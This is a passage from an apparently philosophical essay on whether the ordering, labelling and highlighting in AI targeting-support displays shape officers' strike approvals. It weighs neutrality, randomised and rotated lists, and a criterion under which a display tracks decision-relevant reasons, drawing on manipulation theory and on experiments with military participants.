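Phillips-Brown acknowledges that some philosophers, including Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl, dispute the inference that having several dimensions means there is no correct ranking. If they are right, there may be a correct answer to whether B should rank above C. That would matter a great deal to moral theory, but it wouldn't help a vendor much. Officers would still disagree about how to weigh deaths against military value, and a vendor who programmed one answer would still be taking a side.

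Another objection is that the searcher's purpose settles the weights. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton said that was where the money was. If the two men typed that question into a search engine, different pages would be relevant to each. Phillips-Brown accepts that some purposes fix the weights completely, but says that the purpose of a child who searches for "hurricanes" out of general curiosity doesn't. Officers usually have more definite purposes than the child. An officer ordered to find rocket launchers about to fire needs a list sorted by urgency, and nobody would call that a partisan choice. An officer who has to decide which of the five targets is worth striking also has a definite question, but it doesn't fix the weights, because the law on proportionality doesn't include a formula.

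Phillips-Brown finds the same gap in other systems. A foster care tool might aim to sort children into low, medium and high risk of abuse if they return home, but that aim does not determine whether "high" should start at 10 or 50 percent. The threshold for showing the officer the truck by the barn has the same problem.

Outside values *supplement* relevance when they decide the order of pages that relevance leaves unranked, and they *override* it when they put a less relevant page above a more relevant one. Only supplementing is unavoidable. The EU accused Google of overriding, by ranking its own products above more relevant ones, and Google could have stopped. The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie has doubted whether anyone can accuse a search algorithm of bias when there is no unbiased judgment of relevance to compare it with. Phillips-Brown replies that some comparisons are easy, since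 pages about the basketball player LeBron James are plainly more relevant to a search for his name than a philosopher's academic website is. F and C are also easy to compare. A vendor can defend putting B above C by saying that some order was necessary, but that doesn't justify putting F above C on a list that claims to rank by these measures.

In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010), the legal scholar James Grimmelmann examines eight meanings of search neutrality and concludes that none would lead to sensible regulation. In a 2011 post of the same title on his blog, Laboratorium, he calls equal treatment of websites incoherent, because people use search engines to tell websites apart. He thinks relevance is too vague for regulators to enforce, and he likes objectivity least of all, because it would dictate what users may see. Phillips-Brown points out that the objection to relevance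 is about policy, so Grimmelmann can reject neutrality as a rule without having shown that it is impossible.

One of Grimmelmann's reasons for calling search subjective is that it always involves guessing users' diverse and unknown intentions. This reason is weaker for targeting tools, because a headquarters can ask its officers what they want from a list, or tell them. Grimmelmann's *Speech Engines* proposes that we think of a search engine as an adviser to its users, instead of as a passive conduit or an opinionated editor. That is a good model for a targeting tool too. An adviser can have views about what matters, but one who quietly works towards somebody else's aims has betrayed the client.

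### Ways to avoid ranking the targets

A designer who doesn't want to weigh deaths against value could shuffle the list. Each of the five targets then has an equal chance, 40 percent, of being one of the two the officer examines closely. But after the shuffle the officer still examines only two, and if those are D and A, the display has given them the same advantage as sorting by probability would have.

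The odds in a random selection also depend on what is randomised. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it picks a candidate at random, a Republican gets the interview two times out of three. If it first picks a party at random, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican a one-in-eight chance. The newspaper can treat the candidates equally or the parties equally, but not both. Likewise, if A and D are vehicles and the other three targets are buildings, a designer might draw one of each type, which gives each vehicle a 50 percent chance and each building 33 percent. Double counting also changes the odds. If two sensors report building E and the tool lists it twice, a random draw of two from the six entries picks E at least once 60 percent of the time and each of the others 33 percent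 of the time.

Philosophers disagree about whether randomising is worthwhile. Ivanković and Moles quote T. M. Wilkinson's view that a random layout leaves nobody "under anyone else's control". Grill accepts that randomising avoids intentional steering but thinks it seems silly. Ivanković and Moles find it hard to imagine what a random park would be, or how a doctor could randomise the wording of a diagnosis once a patient has asked for help. A list of targets avoids that difficulty because a computer can shuffle it instantly.

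Their other objection is harder to answer. A designer who truly randomises cannot prevent harmful results, and one who rules out the harmful arrangements has already started designing, so might as well rule out the useless ones too. Suppose there are 100 recommendations and time to examine 20, and one of them is a rocket launcher about to fire on a town. If the list is shuffled, the officer has an 80 percent chance of not getting to it. Any sensible headquarters would exempt the launcher from the shuffle, but then it would be sorting by urgency. Ivanković and Moles concede that removing the designer in this way is sometimes conceivable, however "normatively preposterous". So Wilkinson is right that a shuffle can free officers from a designer's control, but they may then never see the launcher.

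A more systematic method is to rotate the order, as some American states, including Ohio and California, do with candidates' names on ballots. Voters in different places see the names in different orders, which spreads any advantage of coming first. Five officers could get the list A to E in the same way, with the second officer's list starting at B, the third's at C and so on. This would guarantee that each target came first for one officer and in the top two for two officers.

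Rotation suits elections because officials add the votes together, so an advantage for one candidate in one district offsets another candidate's advantage elsewhere. Strikes don't offset each other in this way. If the officer with A and B at the top approves a strike on B that the same officer would have rejected with a different order, another officer's different list doesn't help the people near B. If all five officers voted on every target, rotation would work roughly as it does in elections. Candidates can fairly demand the same chance of being at the top of the ballot, but the people living near B need somebody to look carefully at B, whether or not A gets the same attention.

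Listing targets in order of arrival avoids any judgment of merit and seems fair, but someone must still choose whether the oldest or newest comes first. If the recommendations came in the order D, B, A, E, C, a list with the oldest first puts D and B at the top, and one with the newest first puts C and E there. Arrival also depends on where the headquarters sent its drones that morning, since targets in well-watched areas tend to turn up sooner. And a list with the oldest first can direct the officer to the oldest evidence, even though the age of the evidence is relevant to the decision.

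A map could show the recommendations without listing them. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, describes a company cafeteria that could guide employees past bowls of fruit at the entrance and leave the cookies until the end, or could have an open floor plan with every kind of food clearly marked and equally visible. For the officer, the equivalent of the open floor plan is a map with five identical dots. This map puts no recommendation first, so the claim that every display puts recommendations in some order is too strong if taken literally.

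The rest of the premise still holds. Someone has to choose where the map is centred and how far it zooms out, and two targets close together may look like one. Parmer suggests that employees may pick the fruit because they take the first option that is good enough, and an officer in a hurry could treat the dots the same way, starting near the middle of the screen. Because the designer avoided ranking the targets, the officer has to rank them in little time. This may work well with five dots, but with 500 the officer will need a filter, and someone will have to set its threshold.

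The last option is to let the officer set the weights, which comes closest to the insight into a tool's weighting that Zeiser asks for. But the slider for *w* needs a starting value, and many officers may leave it there. The designer also chooses which measures get a slider, so an officer who can't adjust for the age of the evidence controls only part of the ranking. An officer who already wants to strike B can move the slider until B comes first. A commander could prevent that by fixing the weights before any recommendations come in, but then the officer who approves the strike no longer sets them.

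The officer may not need to choose an exact weight. C and E are the top two for every *w* from 0.32 to about 1.58, so an officer who is sure only that a death should subtract between half a point and one and a half points can still identify them. A tool could show the range of weights over which its ranking holds. If the officer's rough view falls well inside that range, the programmer's exact number doesn't affect which targets get a close look.

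### Which kinds of neutrality a designer can have

Nobody should want a display with no effect in the widest sense, because officers who would approve the same strikes whatever appeared on the screen aren't learning anything from it. Parmer distinguishes features that prompt people to use a mental shortcut from features that they simply take into account, such as a tax on a product. A report of a family in the barn should affect the decision in the second way. A designer might reasonably want the facts, but not the framing, to affect the decision.

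No designer can guarantee that, because it depends on the officer and the case as well as on the screen. In the example, order matters mainly because the officer can examine only two of the five targets. An officer with time for all five would examine the same targets under every sorting rule, though the order might still influence the officer's judgments, and experiments would be needed to measure how much. One principle that Grimmelmann collected, as summarised on the blog The Technium, is that search engines should not distort the information landscape. This assumes that people could see the landscape undistorted. An officer at a headquarters can see the five targets only through some display, so people can only compare one display with another.

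Equal treatment is partly achievable. Every recommendation can have the same type size and buttons, and shuffling or rotating the order can even out the advantage of position over many lists, though positions in any single list will still be unequal. Complete equality would also be undesirable because the tool would not help distinguish an empty truck from a launcher that is about to fire. Grimmelmann makes the same argument about websites.

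Avoiding steering is easier. Designers can decide on other grounds, like Grill's park planner, and a headquarters can insist that nobody with a financial interest in approvals chooses the sorting rule. Phillips-Brown calls this kind of restriction *local* neutrality, because it excludes one type of value instead of all of them. This is a reasonable demand, but it does not address a legitimate complaint. For example, a search engine's operators might favour no political party but give a lot of weight to how well known a subject is. A small, little-known party will then rank low, and it can fairly object that the operators could just as well have chosen other weights. A party whose pages are less relevant under every weighting cannot fairly make that objection.

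The people near B are in the same position as the small party if the tool sorts by military value and officers tend to approve what they see first. Nobody aimed the sorting rule at them, but sorting by fewest deaths would have put B last. Phillips-Brown compares this with the political philosopher Alan Patten's distinction between neutrality of aim and neutrality of effects. A vendor can prove that it did not aim to steer officers towards B and still have no answer for why it chose a rule that did.

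A tool that ranks every target from best to worst must take sides when the measures conflict. A tool could avoid this by listing F below C and E and showing the three measures for the other five targets side by side, unranked. Even this display is neutral only about how to weight the measures. Someone still chose to count deaths but not injuries, and to show the average number of deaths, which is six both for a strike certain to kill six people and for one with a ten percent chance of killing sixty.

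On some questions a tool should not be neutral. Many photocopiers will not copy banknotes, which in Phillips-Brown's terms makes them less than neutral copiers, and few people would want that changed. Phillips-Brown also thinks it is presumably good that a search engine withholds child abuse images from people who want them and search for them. A targeting tool overrides its own ranking in the same way if it will not recommend a marked hospital, however high its score, without first sending the case to a lawyer. Officers cannot reasonably differ over the protection of hospitals, so a tool that was neutral about it would be worse.

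## The reply that framing can track the reasons that matter

A tool that holds back a marked hospital until a lawyer has reviewed the case strongly influences officers. Few people would object, because the influence depends on the building being a hospital, which ought to count. If it turned out to be a barracks, the tool would list it like any other target. A sorting bug that puts a truck parked by a barn at the top of the queue may influence officers just as much, but it would put the truck there even if it belonged to a farmer.

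People who make the main reply to the inevitability argument accept that every display frames and that framing changes what officers approve. They then ask whether a particular framing makes the officer's choice depend on the reasons relevant to the decision. Ivanković and Moles called for a similar move when they said the dispute should be about content instead of form, but critics of a display still need a way to tell good content from bad.

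### Two conditions

A framing tracks the reasons when it meets both of these conditions:

- sensitivity: if a decision-relevant fact changes, what the display conveys changes with it
- stability: if only an irrelevant feature changes, what the display conveys stays the same

Suppose soldiers have been loading the truck with ammunition, but then they unload it and the farmer drives it to market. Sensitivity requires the display to convey a weaker case for the strike, whether through a new label, a lower place in the list or a different colour. Now suppose the soldiers are still loading the truck, but a vendor update changes how the software breaks ties, or someone renames the target from Walrus to Anvil. Stability requires the display to convey the same case as before.

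Let *r* stand for the decision-relevant facts, *n* for everything else that can affect the screen, and *D*(*r*, *n*) for what the display conveys. Stability means that *D*(*r*, *n*) = *D*(*r*, *n*′) for every *n* and *n*′. Sensitivity means that *D*(*r*, *n*) differs from *D*(*r*′, *n*) whenever *r* and *r*′ differ in a way that bears on the decision. The difference also has to go in the right direction, because a box that turned from red to green as families moved into the barn would satisfy the formula but mislead viewers.

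Framing can track facts about the target even though, by definition, it could change while those facts stay the same. The designer could have picked any colour for the box, but once the designer has settled on a rule, such as red if the tool has detected weapons on the truck and yellow if it hasn't, the colour depends on the facts. The conditions therefore apply to the rule behind the display. Nobody can tell from a single screen whether a tool meets them, because a tool that puts a red box over a truck full of weapons might put a red box over everything.

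A display conveys whatever an officer with normal training would conclude from it. It can respond only to evidence the tool has, so if a family enters the barn after the drone has left, no label will show it. But the age of the footage also matters to the decision, so a display that tracks the reasons will convey more doubt as the footage gets older. Only the display as a whole has to be sensitive to the reasons. The typeface doesn't have to vary with the number of civilians, as long as something else on the screen does and the typeface conveys nothing about them.

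### Influence that is careless of reasons

Philosophers who study manipulation had already worked out similar tests for the ways people influence each other. They usually contrast manipulation with coercion and with rational persuasion. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises the question of whether all influence that is neither of these counts as manipulation. If it does, every display is manipulative, because a place in a queue influences people without being a threat or an argument.

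Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues against the common view that manipulators bypass or subvert the other person's reasoning. One of the paper's cases involves framing. Ms Jackson is ninety, probably has less than six months to live, and wants every available treatment. Her doctor has already decided not to give her an expensive cure for a minor ailment, but he would rather she turned it down herself. So he tells her that 10 percent of patients don't survive the treatment, rather than that 90 percent do, and she declines. The figure is accurate, and the doctor has a reason for wanting her to decline, since she is unlikely to live long enough to benefit and another patient would go without. But he chose the wording for its effect on her, and she can't learn that reason from it. A vendor does something similar if it prints "90 percent chance that no civilian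 is harmed" because officers approve more strikes when the risk is worded that way.

In a working draft, *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin proposes that manipulators all influence people in a way that fails to track reasons. He contrasts them with honest persuaders, who usually stop when they notice a flaw in their argument, even if the listener hasn't noticed it and is going along. A manipulator carries on because the argument is working. The manipulated person may still end up doing what there was good reason to do, but Gorin calls that "normative luck".

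Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, describes manipulation as careless influence. On his definition, you manipulate people if you aim to get them to do, think or feel something by some method and disregard whether the method shows them whatever reasons they have for it. His example is Headspace, a meditation app that sends users reminders to be mindful. Its designers aren't manipulating anyone if they chose the reminders because the messages show users a reason to stop and meditate, but they are if they would have sent them anyway to keep people using the app.

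Klenk's definition covers what manipulators do and leaves open what it is to be manipulated. Authorship, however, concerns the officer, who sees the same screen whether the vendor or a bug put the truck at the top. The reply therefore applies the question "would it have been different?" to the display instead of the designer's choice. This also removes Klenk's worry that software may be careless by nature, since most of the systems he had in mind couldn't represent causes, let alone reasons. A label can track the number of people in a barn without caring about it, just as a thermometer tracks the temperature.

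Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control also contains a tracking condition, but it applies to the system, which could respond to the relevant moral reasons without displaying them. Software that silently deleted every target near a school, for example, would respond to a good moral reason, but the officer would never learn that the school was there.

### Framing that gives reasons

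A display can meet the two conditions only if order, wording and colour can carry information, and the philosopher Neil Levy thinks they often do. In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, he rejects the assumption, shared by the usual defence and the usual criticism of nudges, that nudges work on the irrational parts of our minds. Someone who jumps back from a long thin shape on the path has responded sensibly to the evidence, even if the shape turns out to be a stick and not a snake. There is evidence that people who keep a default take it as an implicit recommendation, and he thinks voters lean slightly towards the first name on a ballot because first options often are the best ones. Levy thinks quick responses like these are a kind of reasoning, and that well-designed nudges give it information it can handle.

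On this view, officers who start at the top of a list are behaving reasonably, because staff in most headquarters do put the important items first. The harm comes when a tool orders the list by some other rule, which misleads officers about which items are important.

Parmer sympathises with Levy but points to tobacco advertisements, which draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke. That fact is no reason to buy cigarettes. Making a fact stand out gives people a reason only if the fact is itself a reason, so Levy's argument can't defend nudges in general.

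Sher and McKenzie's *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006) makes a related point about wording. It argues that two logically equivalent descriptions may not be "information equivalent". They are information equivalent only if nobody can infer anything relevant to the choice from which one the speaker picked. In the standard example, people rate ground beef more favourably when the label says "75% lean" than when it says "25% fat". Leong and colleagues (2017) describe one explanation, that the word "lean" makes people think of the good points first. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) restate the other, that "75% lean" implies that beef is usually less lean than this. A shopper who draws that conclusion has a clue about how this beef compares with other beef. People whose choices flip between two descriptions have therefore made a mistake only if the descriptions are information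 equivalent as well as logically equivalent.

Framing gives a clue to the speaker's judgment only if the speaker chooses words to fit the case. An analyst who is worried about a strike may say "there's a ten percent chance we kill somebody", while one who isn't may say "ninety percent, nobody gets hurt", and an officer can hear the difference. When software prints the same sentence for every target, the wording isn't a sign of worry or confidence, but an officer with years of briefings behind them may still hear worry or reassurance in it.

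The clue also depends on shared aims. On a conference poster, Leong (2018) reports an experiment in which some speakers and listeners were competing. These speakers no longer chose their wording according to how an item compared with the usual level, and their listeners stopped drawing different conclusions from different wordings. Listeners can therefore protect themselves if they know that the speaker's interests conflict with theirs. An officer who doesn't know that a vendor earns more when approvals rise can't make that adjustment.

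### Four displays

The five invented targets from the worked example show what the conditions rule out. The table repeats two of the tool's estimates and adds the minutes an aircraft would need to reach each target.

| Target | Probability that it is military | Expected civilian deaths | Minutes until a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0 | 25 |
| B | 0.80 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 0.70 | 1 | 40 |
| D | 0.90 | 4 | 9 |
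| E | 0.60 | 2 | 15 |

If the targets are listed by expected civilian deaths, fewest first, the order is A, C, E, D, B. If half the people near B leave and its estimate falls to three, B moves above D, as sensitivity requires. Renaming the targets or moving the aircraft changes nothing, as stability requires. But if new footage cuts the probability that E is military from 0.60 to 0.10, E stays third. The list tracks one reason and ignores the others, which is acceptable if the rest of the screen shows them and the officer knows what the order means. An officer who takes it for an overall ranking will read C's second place as an endorsement, although the tool's estimate is a 30 percent chance that C isn't military. Listing the most deaths first would track the same fact and would suit an officer who wants to check the dangerous cases first.

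**A list by ease of strike.** The order is now B, D, E, A, C. If a commander diverts the nearest aircraft, leaving B 30 minutes away, B drops to fourth, although nothing has changed about B or the people near it. If refugees camp beside D and the expected deaths there rise from 4 to 20, D stays second. This list fails both conditions as a guide to approval, though air staff could still sensibly use it to schedule strikes that an officer has already approved. Speed can also matter to approval, for instance when a launcher is about to fire, but then the relevant fact is how soon it will fire, which a list of flying times doesn't include.

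**"Confirmed" on a probability of 0.7.** Suppose the tool prints "confirmed" on every object that scores at least 0.70, including C. If the scores are accurate, 30 out of every 100 objects scored at 0.70 aren't military, compared with one in 100 of those scored at 0.99. Using the same word for both groups hides a thirtyfold difference in the chance of a mistake. The word also appears when a score rises only from 0.69 to 0.70, and most officers will take it to mean that somebody checked. A headquarters could give the word a definite meaning, such as agreement between two independent sources. Otherwise the tool would do better to say that about 7 in 10 objects like this are military. Levy notes that people understand statistics much better as such frequencies than as percentages.

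A display that draws every recommendation in red is perfectly stable, because nothing can change the colour, and it fails sensitivity for the same reason. That failure wouldn't matter if red meant only that the tool had drawn the box, since other parts of the screen could give the reasons. But officers who have learned NATO symbols read red as hostile and yellow as unknown, so they will take a red box over E to mean that E is hostile, when the tool gives that a probability of 0.60. Grey boxes would be just as stable and much less misleading.

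### Whose list of reasons?

The conditions depend on a distinction between relevant and irrelevant facts, and people disagree about which facts are relevant. One headquarters may count the people who will fall ill if a strike destroys a water pump, while another counts only those the blast is likely to hit. If a display changes with the number of households that use the pump, the first headquarters will think it is responding to a relevant fact, while the second will think it is unstable.

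Gorin's cases show that "the officer's reasons" can mean either the reasons the officer believes there are or the reasons there really are. In one case, Jacques believes that life would be meaningless without God and that nobody has reason to go on with a meaningless life. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the best arguments against God's existence, and Jacques kills himself. He has reasoned correctly from what he believes, but most people would say that he had no good reason to do it. An officer might similarly believe that everyone near an enemy truck is a fighter, so that eight people in the barn make the strike more attractive. A display that presented those people as eight more targets would match the officer's beliefs, but it would present a reason against the strike as a reason for it.

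For this reason, the law has to supply part of the list. Officers who disagree about how much weight civilian deaths deserve are still exercising judgment, but an officer who gives them none, or who reverses the presumption that people whose status is in doubt are civilians, is leaving out something the law requires. Zeiser asks whether the relevant reasons are the decision-maker's own or those anyone ought to have. The answer is mixed, because the facts that must appear don't depend on the officer, while much of the weighing does.

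Disagreement about the rest matters less than it seems to. Every headquarters would count the number of people in the barn as relevant, and none would count a target's code name or the vendor's sales figures. The sorting bug is therefore a fault on any reasonable list of reasons. For disputed facts like the pump, a designer has to say which list the tool uses. Otherwise the vendor's claim that its display tracks the reasons has no definite meaning, and a commander who disagrees with the list can't object to it.

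### When the display leaves nothing to weigh

Suppose a tool shows only a single light, green for "strike" and red for "don't", and always gets the balance of reasons right. It satisfies both conditions for every fact that could change that balance. But an officer who obeys it contributes only a click, so tracking can't be sufficient for authorship.

Less extreme displays have the same problem. The formula that multiplied probability by value and subtracted half a point for each expected death responds to all three measures. If the expected deaths at E rise from two to four, E's score falls from 5.0 to 4.0 and E drops below B. An officer who sees only the new order knows that something has got worse for E, but not what. The officer also can't tell that E would have kept its place if the formula had subtracted a tenth of a point per death instead.

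Klenk's later paper *Interpersonal Manipulation* offers a stronger requirement. It explains "reason revealing" as helping someone act in a way that reasons support because the person recognises those reasons, so happening to do the right thing isn't enough. Applied to displays, this means that the officer's choice has to depend on the officer's understanding of the reasons. The green light and the bare ranking both fail this requirement, while a ranking that shows the deaths at E beside the new score does much better.

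Levy could answer that following good advice is a way of responding to reasons. Parmer partly supports him, because sticking with a default can be better than relying on one's own information when an expert set the default as a recommendation. This seems right for questions of fact. A probability that combines forty sensor readings replaces work that officers have always left to analysts, and they can accept it much as they accept a map. But how many deaths would be excessive isn't something an expert can measure for the officer. If the display settles that, whoever chose the half point makes the most valuable part of the decision.

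Parmer also describes a case in which something goes wrong even though people reason soundly. A grocer puts high-profit snacks by the entrance and better ones, at about the same price, by the tills. Customers sensibly take the first snack that is good enough, and the grocer relies on this to sell them the worse product. Parmer considers whether the customers fail to guide themselves, perhaps because the choice isn't really theirs or because they wouldn't endorse it on reflection. He argues that the trick works better the more wholeheartedly they choose. He concludes that the grocer leaves their self-guidance intact but undermines their autonomy in some other respect.

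Suppose a targeting tool puts lawful but nearly pointless strikes at the top of its queue, and the officer examines each one carefully, approves four and runs out of time. The officer is the author of each approval, but not of the choice to strike those four rather than targets further down. Nobody in the headquarters judged that those four were a better use of the aircraft, and if anyone made that decision, it was the person who wrote the sorting rule.

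### When only the designer knows what red means

Gorin's draft identifies three places where influence can fail to track reasons: the influencer's motives, the means of influence, and the state of mind of the person influenced. A conscientious designer can get the first two right and still fail on the third. Suppose the designer makes boxes red only when two independent sources agree that the target is military. The rule is sensitive and stable, but nobody has explained it to the officer, who approves red boxes because they tend to get approved.

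Parmer discusses the equivalent for ballots. Suppose some voters simply pick the first candidate and, unknown to them, the candidates are listed from best to worst. They choose well, but they would probably deny that being listed first is a reason to vote for someone. Parmer accepts that this counts against the rule they are following, and takes it into account in three conditions for responsible nudging. The mental shortcut that the nudge relies on must be a good rule in that situation. It must draw on the person's own view of the reasons. And the person must be able to override it on seeing a stronger reason to do something else, or a reason to disregard the rule altogether.

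The last specification gives a practical way to distinguish following from judging. Suppose the officer learns that one of the two sources behind the red boxes has been copying the other. An officer who understood what the colour meant will stop relying on it, because the news removes what made it a reason. If the officer keeps approving red boxes, they were following the colour. Parmer adds that he knew of no study that had directly tested whether people's contrary judgments interrupt shortcuts of this kind. If they don't, he says, the claim that nudging undermines self-guidance would be considerably stronger.

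The link can also fail because of what the designer intends. In one of Gorin's cases, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and until then gives you excellent advice so that you will believe it. Then they have to leave the country and never tell the lie. Gorin thinks you were manipulated all along, though every piece of advice was good. A vendor might likewise supply an accurate display for the trial period, intending to change the sorting rule once it has the contract. During the trial, the officers' decisions are as much their own as they would be with an honest vendor, because they see and understand the same reasons. The commander has still been wronged, and also has a practical worry, because nothing in the vendor's plans would keep the display accurate once accuracy no longer served its interests.

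Good intentions don't guarantee that framing tracks the reasons that matter, either. A designer who hates bombing might add "possible school nearby" to every doubtful target, whether or not there was a school. Klenk thinks that someone who cares about the outcome but not about how they influence people is manipulating them, and Gorin classes helpful influence of this sort as paternalistic manipulation. The false warnings might save lives, but they would also leave officers unable to tell when a school really was nearby.

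### Signs that usually work

Suppose 90 out of 100 trucks parked overnight beside an ammunition depot belong to the army, so the tool labels such trucks "military". One truck parked there is delivering flour to the village next door. The label tracks what matters across many trucks, but not for this one, because the tool would apply the same label whether soldiers or bakers had loaded it.

Demanding displays without proxies would be hopeless. A photograph is a proxy for a truck, and the score is a proxy for what an expert would say about the photograph. Levy makes a similar point about quick judgments. They go wrong in situations they don't suit, but so does careful reflection. His example is the argument that all elephants have big ears and Dumbo has big ears, so Dumbo is an elephant. People tend to accept the reasoning because the conclusion is true.

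Designers can show the proxy itself instead of the conclusion drawn from it. "Parked beside the depot overnight" is as informative as "military" about trucks in general, and it lets an officer who knows about the bakery ask whether the truck belongs to it. The tool should also stop relying on the proxy when it has better evidence. If the footage shows sacks of flour in the back, where the truck was parked hardly matters, and keeping the label "military" would leave out a decision-relevant fact that the tool already has.

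A proxy can also fail without the officer losing authorship of the decision. Suppose an officer knows that the truck was labelled "military" because of where it was parked, checks what there is to check and approves the strike that kills the baker. The decision is mistaken but still the officer's own, and commanders have always made honest mistakes on good evidence. If the officer approves the same strike thinking "military" meant that someone had identified the truck, the framing left out the one doubt that might have changed the decision, though the tool could have shown it.

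### Degrees of tracking

A display can track reasons to different degrees, since it may respond to some reasons and not others, or respond late or weakly. But whether the decision was the officer's seems to be a yes-or-no question, so degrees of tracking look like a poor basis for answering it.

One way out is to treat authorship as a matter of degree, as Zeiser does. People still need yes-or-no answers, for example when a headquarters decides whether it can use a tool at all. Klenk's treatment of manipulation suggests how to combine degrees with yes-or-no answers. For him, you either manipulate someone or you don't, but how wrong it is depends on the context, so manipulating a small child is often fine and becomes less acceptable as the child grows up. Authorship could work the other way round, as a matter of degree on which people draw a line for practical purposes. Where they draw it can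 reasonably depend on the stakes. A warehouse may accept that a tired clerk mostly follows the screen when reordering paper, but a strike that may kill a family calls for a higher standard.

Drawing a line is harder because a display can track some reasons well and others badly. Suppose a display responds perfectly to nine decision-relevant facts but not at all to the tenth, that the building is a hospital. It would score 90 percent on average, and the officer would approve an unlawful strike. Because any one of these facts can be enough to rule out a strike, a display is only about as good as its response to the fact it handles worst. Designers will need tests to measure that response, but improving it is clearly worth more than refining the responses that are already good.

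### Where the two sides now stand

Defenders of the inevitability argument and people who make the tracking reply both accept that every display influences officers, and both reject the pessimist's claim that the decisions officers reach from a display therefore can't fully be their own. Both can accept that framing doesn't necessarily spoil a decision, and both are skeptical of designers who claim to have had no influence. Levy goes further than most defenders on this last point. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), he argues that refusing to nudge can itself threaten autonomy, because it deprives people of good reasons. For example, the shuffled list could leave a rocket launcher unseen.

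The two views disagree about particular displays. A defender who thinks that framing alone can never take a decision away from the officer has to say the same about a red box that means two sources agree and a red box that means nothing. Someone who makes the tracking reply can say that the meaningless box gives the officer a false reason, and that if the approval rests on that reason, the decision isn't fully the officer's own. On the defender's view, the vendor can fully defend the red by saying that some colour was inevitable, but on the tracking view the vendor also has to explain what would make the box stop being red.

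The inevitability argument holds in one kind of case. Suppose two targets match on every decision-relevant fact. A list has to put one above the other, and since no reason favours either, the order has to depend on something irrelevant, such as the code name. The tool can mark the two as tied so that their order conveys nothing, but the officer will still read one first, and on a busy night may read only that one. No designer could prevent that, and nobody can fairly complain about it. Critics can still check that the targets really are tied, rather than listed as equal only because the search radius stopped short of a clinic beside one of them.

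## Experiments on whether order, labels and highlighting change judgments

Line 2 of the inevitability argument is that order, wording and emphasis influence which recommendations officers approve. The only numbers given for it so far, a rise from 45 to 60 approvals in 100 when the truck moved to the top of the queue, are fictional. Researchers have run real experiments with military participants since at least the 1990s. Changing the display altered what people did in some of them and had no detectable effect in others.

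### The order of the evidence

Adelman and colleagues (1996) found that officers operating Patriot, an American air defence missile system, gave more weight to the information that came first. Perrin and colleagues (2001) found that the order of information also swayed the judgments of active-duty US Navy officers in a simulation of defending a ship.

For a question of fact, this is a mistake. Suppose an officer thinks the truck by the barn is equally likely to be military or civilian. One report, that it spent the night beside an ammunition depot, is three times as likely if the truck is military. Another, that men were unloading flour from it, is three times as likely if it is civilian. If the reports are independent, the first raises the probability that the truck is military from 50 to 75 percent, and the second brings it back to 50. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 25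 percent and then returns to 50. But an officer who moves only half as far as the second report warrants ends at 62.5 percent if the depot report comes first and at 37.5 percent if the flour report does. The order of the same two reports then determines whether the officer thinks the truck is probably military.

A later report sometimes deserves more weight because it is newer. In that case, it matters when somebody saw the truck, not when the report reached the screen, and a tool can display the time of each sighting.

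These results don't carry over directly to a list of targets, where the order also affects which targets the officer gets to at all.

The Navy officers showed no gain-or-loss framing bias, whereas in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem the majority preference reversed when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths. The officers may have differed because a simulated ship gave them more information than two sentences about an imaginary disease, or because of their training. Jang and colleagues have planned a test that is closer to targeting. Participants will read about a high-value target or the disarming of an improvised bomb, in positive or negative wording, and in either military jargon or language that an AI system has simplified. The researchers hypothesize that positive, simplified versions will increase compliance.

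### What highlighting hides

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested highlighting for the US Army with sixteen people, half of them civilians and half Army personnel. The participants wore glasses that simulated a helmet display and searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain projected on the walls of a room. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, and turned into a sighting mark once the target came into view. The soldiers and the other mines had no arrow.

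On about one trial in ten, a nuclear device also appeared close to a tank or a soldier. It never had an arrow, but the experimenters told everyone that reporting it took priority over everything else, and drew it with more contrast to make it easier to see.

The arrows helped people find the targets they expected, but drew attention away from the nuclear device, an effect that Yeh and colleagues call cognitive tunnelling. Every arrow pointed at a real target, so the harm came from leaving the device unmarked.

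The design allows a second explanation. Each trial ended when the participant had found and reported one object, so someone whom an arrow led quickly to a tank had less time to come across the device, even if their attention had not narrowed. The difference matters little for a targeting tool, because an officer who has found what the tool recommended may also stop looking. If a yellow box surrounds the truck but not a family walking towards the barn in plain view, the officer may not see the family. A display that tracks the reasons has to make the officer aware of the family, and showing them in the footage may not be enough.

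Yeh and colleagues also varied where the arrow and the mark appeared. In one version they stayed at a fixed place in the glasses, and the mark showed only that the target was somewhere in view. In the other, the arrow moved around the edge of the view as the person's head turned, and the mark sat on the target itself, showing exactly where it was. People noticed the nuclear device more often with the second version. Any display will make some things stand out, but how much people miss as a result depends partly on choices the designer makes, such as this one.

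The study had only 16 participants, half of them graduate students or university staff. They searched for targets, whereas an approving officer judges targets that software has already found. Real cues are also less reliable than the ones in that study. *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) tested cues that were occasionally wrong. Its 56 participants searched for one object in a room that contained 48 objects.

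### Labels on something people can see

Wrongly labelling an object could get somebody killed. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on how labels affect decisions to shoot. Each of 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner protecting a patrol from 500 metres away with a remote-controlled weapon. They watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached with a rifle or a camera, or walked past with a gun or a phone. The cadets could click to shoot, but were ordered to do so only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels in the style of object-recognition software, some had incorrect labels and some had none.

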